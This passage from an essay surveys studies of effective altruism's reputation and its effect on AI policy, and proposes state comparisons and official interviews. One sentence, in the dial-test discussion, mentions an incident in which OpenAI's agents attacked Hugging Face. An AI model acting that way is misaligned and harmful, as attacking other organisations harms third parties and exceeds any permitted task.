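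Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Several studies come close, and each changes or omits something that matters.

In one Rethink Priorities study, about 2,100 American adults saw either the names of ideas such as effective altruism and longtermism, descriptions without the names, or both. People liked most of the names less than the descriptions, largely because more of them stayed neutral about a name they didn't understand. In another study, about 1,200 British adults read names with descriptions. They liked "AI safety" slightly more than "effective altruism" and liked longtermism much less than either. The researchers weighted the British answers by votes in the 2024 election, so the survey came after both scandals. Effective altruism still scored about as well as action on climate change.

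So the British public doesn't recoil from the idea once somebody explains it. But the respondents were judging only a concept. Stigma attaches to people, and the same respondents might like effective altruism and still distrust an adviser paid by a billionaire. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities effective altruism brand strategy research* records a grant of $88,240 to the pollster for experiments on EA branding. Open Philanthropy is the movement's largest funder and has an interest in the results of such work. It could easily pay for the missing experiment too, though the result would be easier to believe if an independent funder paid for it.

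Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes something closer to a real campaign. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how convincing they find each sentence. In July 2026, focus groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and the message became much more persuasive.

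That is a useful hint for anyone with a reputation problem, since people don't need to trust a spokesman to be persuaded by an accident. But the comparison is poor evidence about EA stigma, because Musk and Altman are not effective altruists, and conservatives may simply have distrusted technology bosses. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, did not assign people to versions at random, and give no sample size. One finding does bear on how much stigma matters. In the first round, people supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which suggests that advocates could lose the argument about extinction and still win support for a law.

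Two other surveys had most of what is needed to measure stigma. One, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), showed voters quotations from public figures but hid the speakers' names to avoid bias. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 35% agreed with David Sacks that the country should remove red tape. Showing the names to half of the respondents would have measured how much the names affected agreement.

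*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did name the writers whose arguments it tested. It randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked for the FTX Future Fund, or a baseline WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. But each writer made a different argument, so a bad reaction to Aschenbrenner's passage would not have shown whether experts objected to him or to what he wrote.

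### Comparing American states and asking officials

American states offer a better comparison than foreign countries because they share a president, a national press and both scandals. A researcher could collect every state bill on frontier AI since 2023, record whether opponents brought up the sponsors' EA ties, and compare what happened to bills that imposed similar duties. Comparing only states run by Democrats would remove much of the effect of party.

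The different fates of SB 1047 and SB 53 offer some evidence, but two bills from one state can't support a general conclusion, and few states have considered anything similar. A good study would also need data on how voters in each state felt about AI. Toscano and Stone surveyed nearly 6,200 people, with separate samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, but none of those is among the three states that have passed such laws. No study comparing states in this way seems to exist yet.

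Interviews could uncover appointments and meetings that EA's reputation prevented. The interviewer would ask officials why each candidate on a shortlist succeeded or failed, and would mention EA only at the end to avoid leading them to the expected answer. The interviews would also have to cover candidates without EA ties, because many good applicants fail for ordinary reasons such as pay, nationality or a slow security clearance.

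No one appears to have done this. The closest thing is VentureBeat's reporting from early 2024, which quotes six people on EA's influence. Only one was a former official, and none described a rejected candidate. Another, who led AI research at a cybersecurity training company, had heard of EA but thought it was something like an AI ethics organisation, so even specialists may not know enough about EA to object to someone's ties to it.

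Officials do answer researchers' questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, though the surveys were about AI policy, not EA. Many of the federal officials who handled the relevant appointments left with the Biden administration in January 2025, and former officials can usually speak more freely about whom they turned down.
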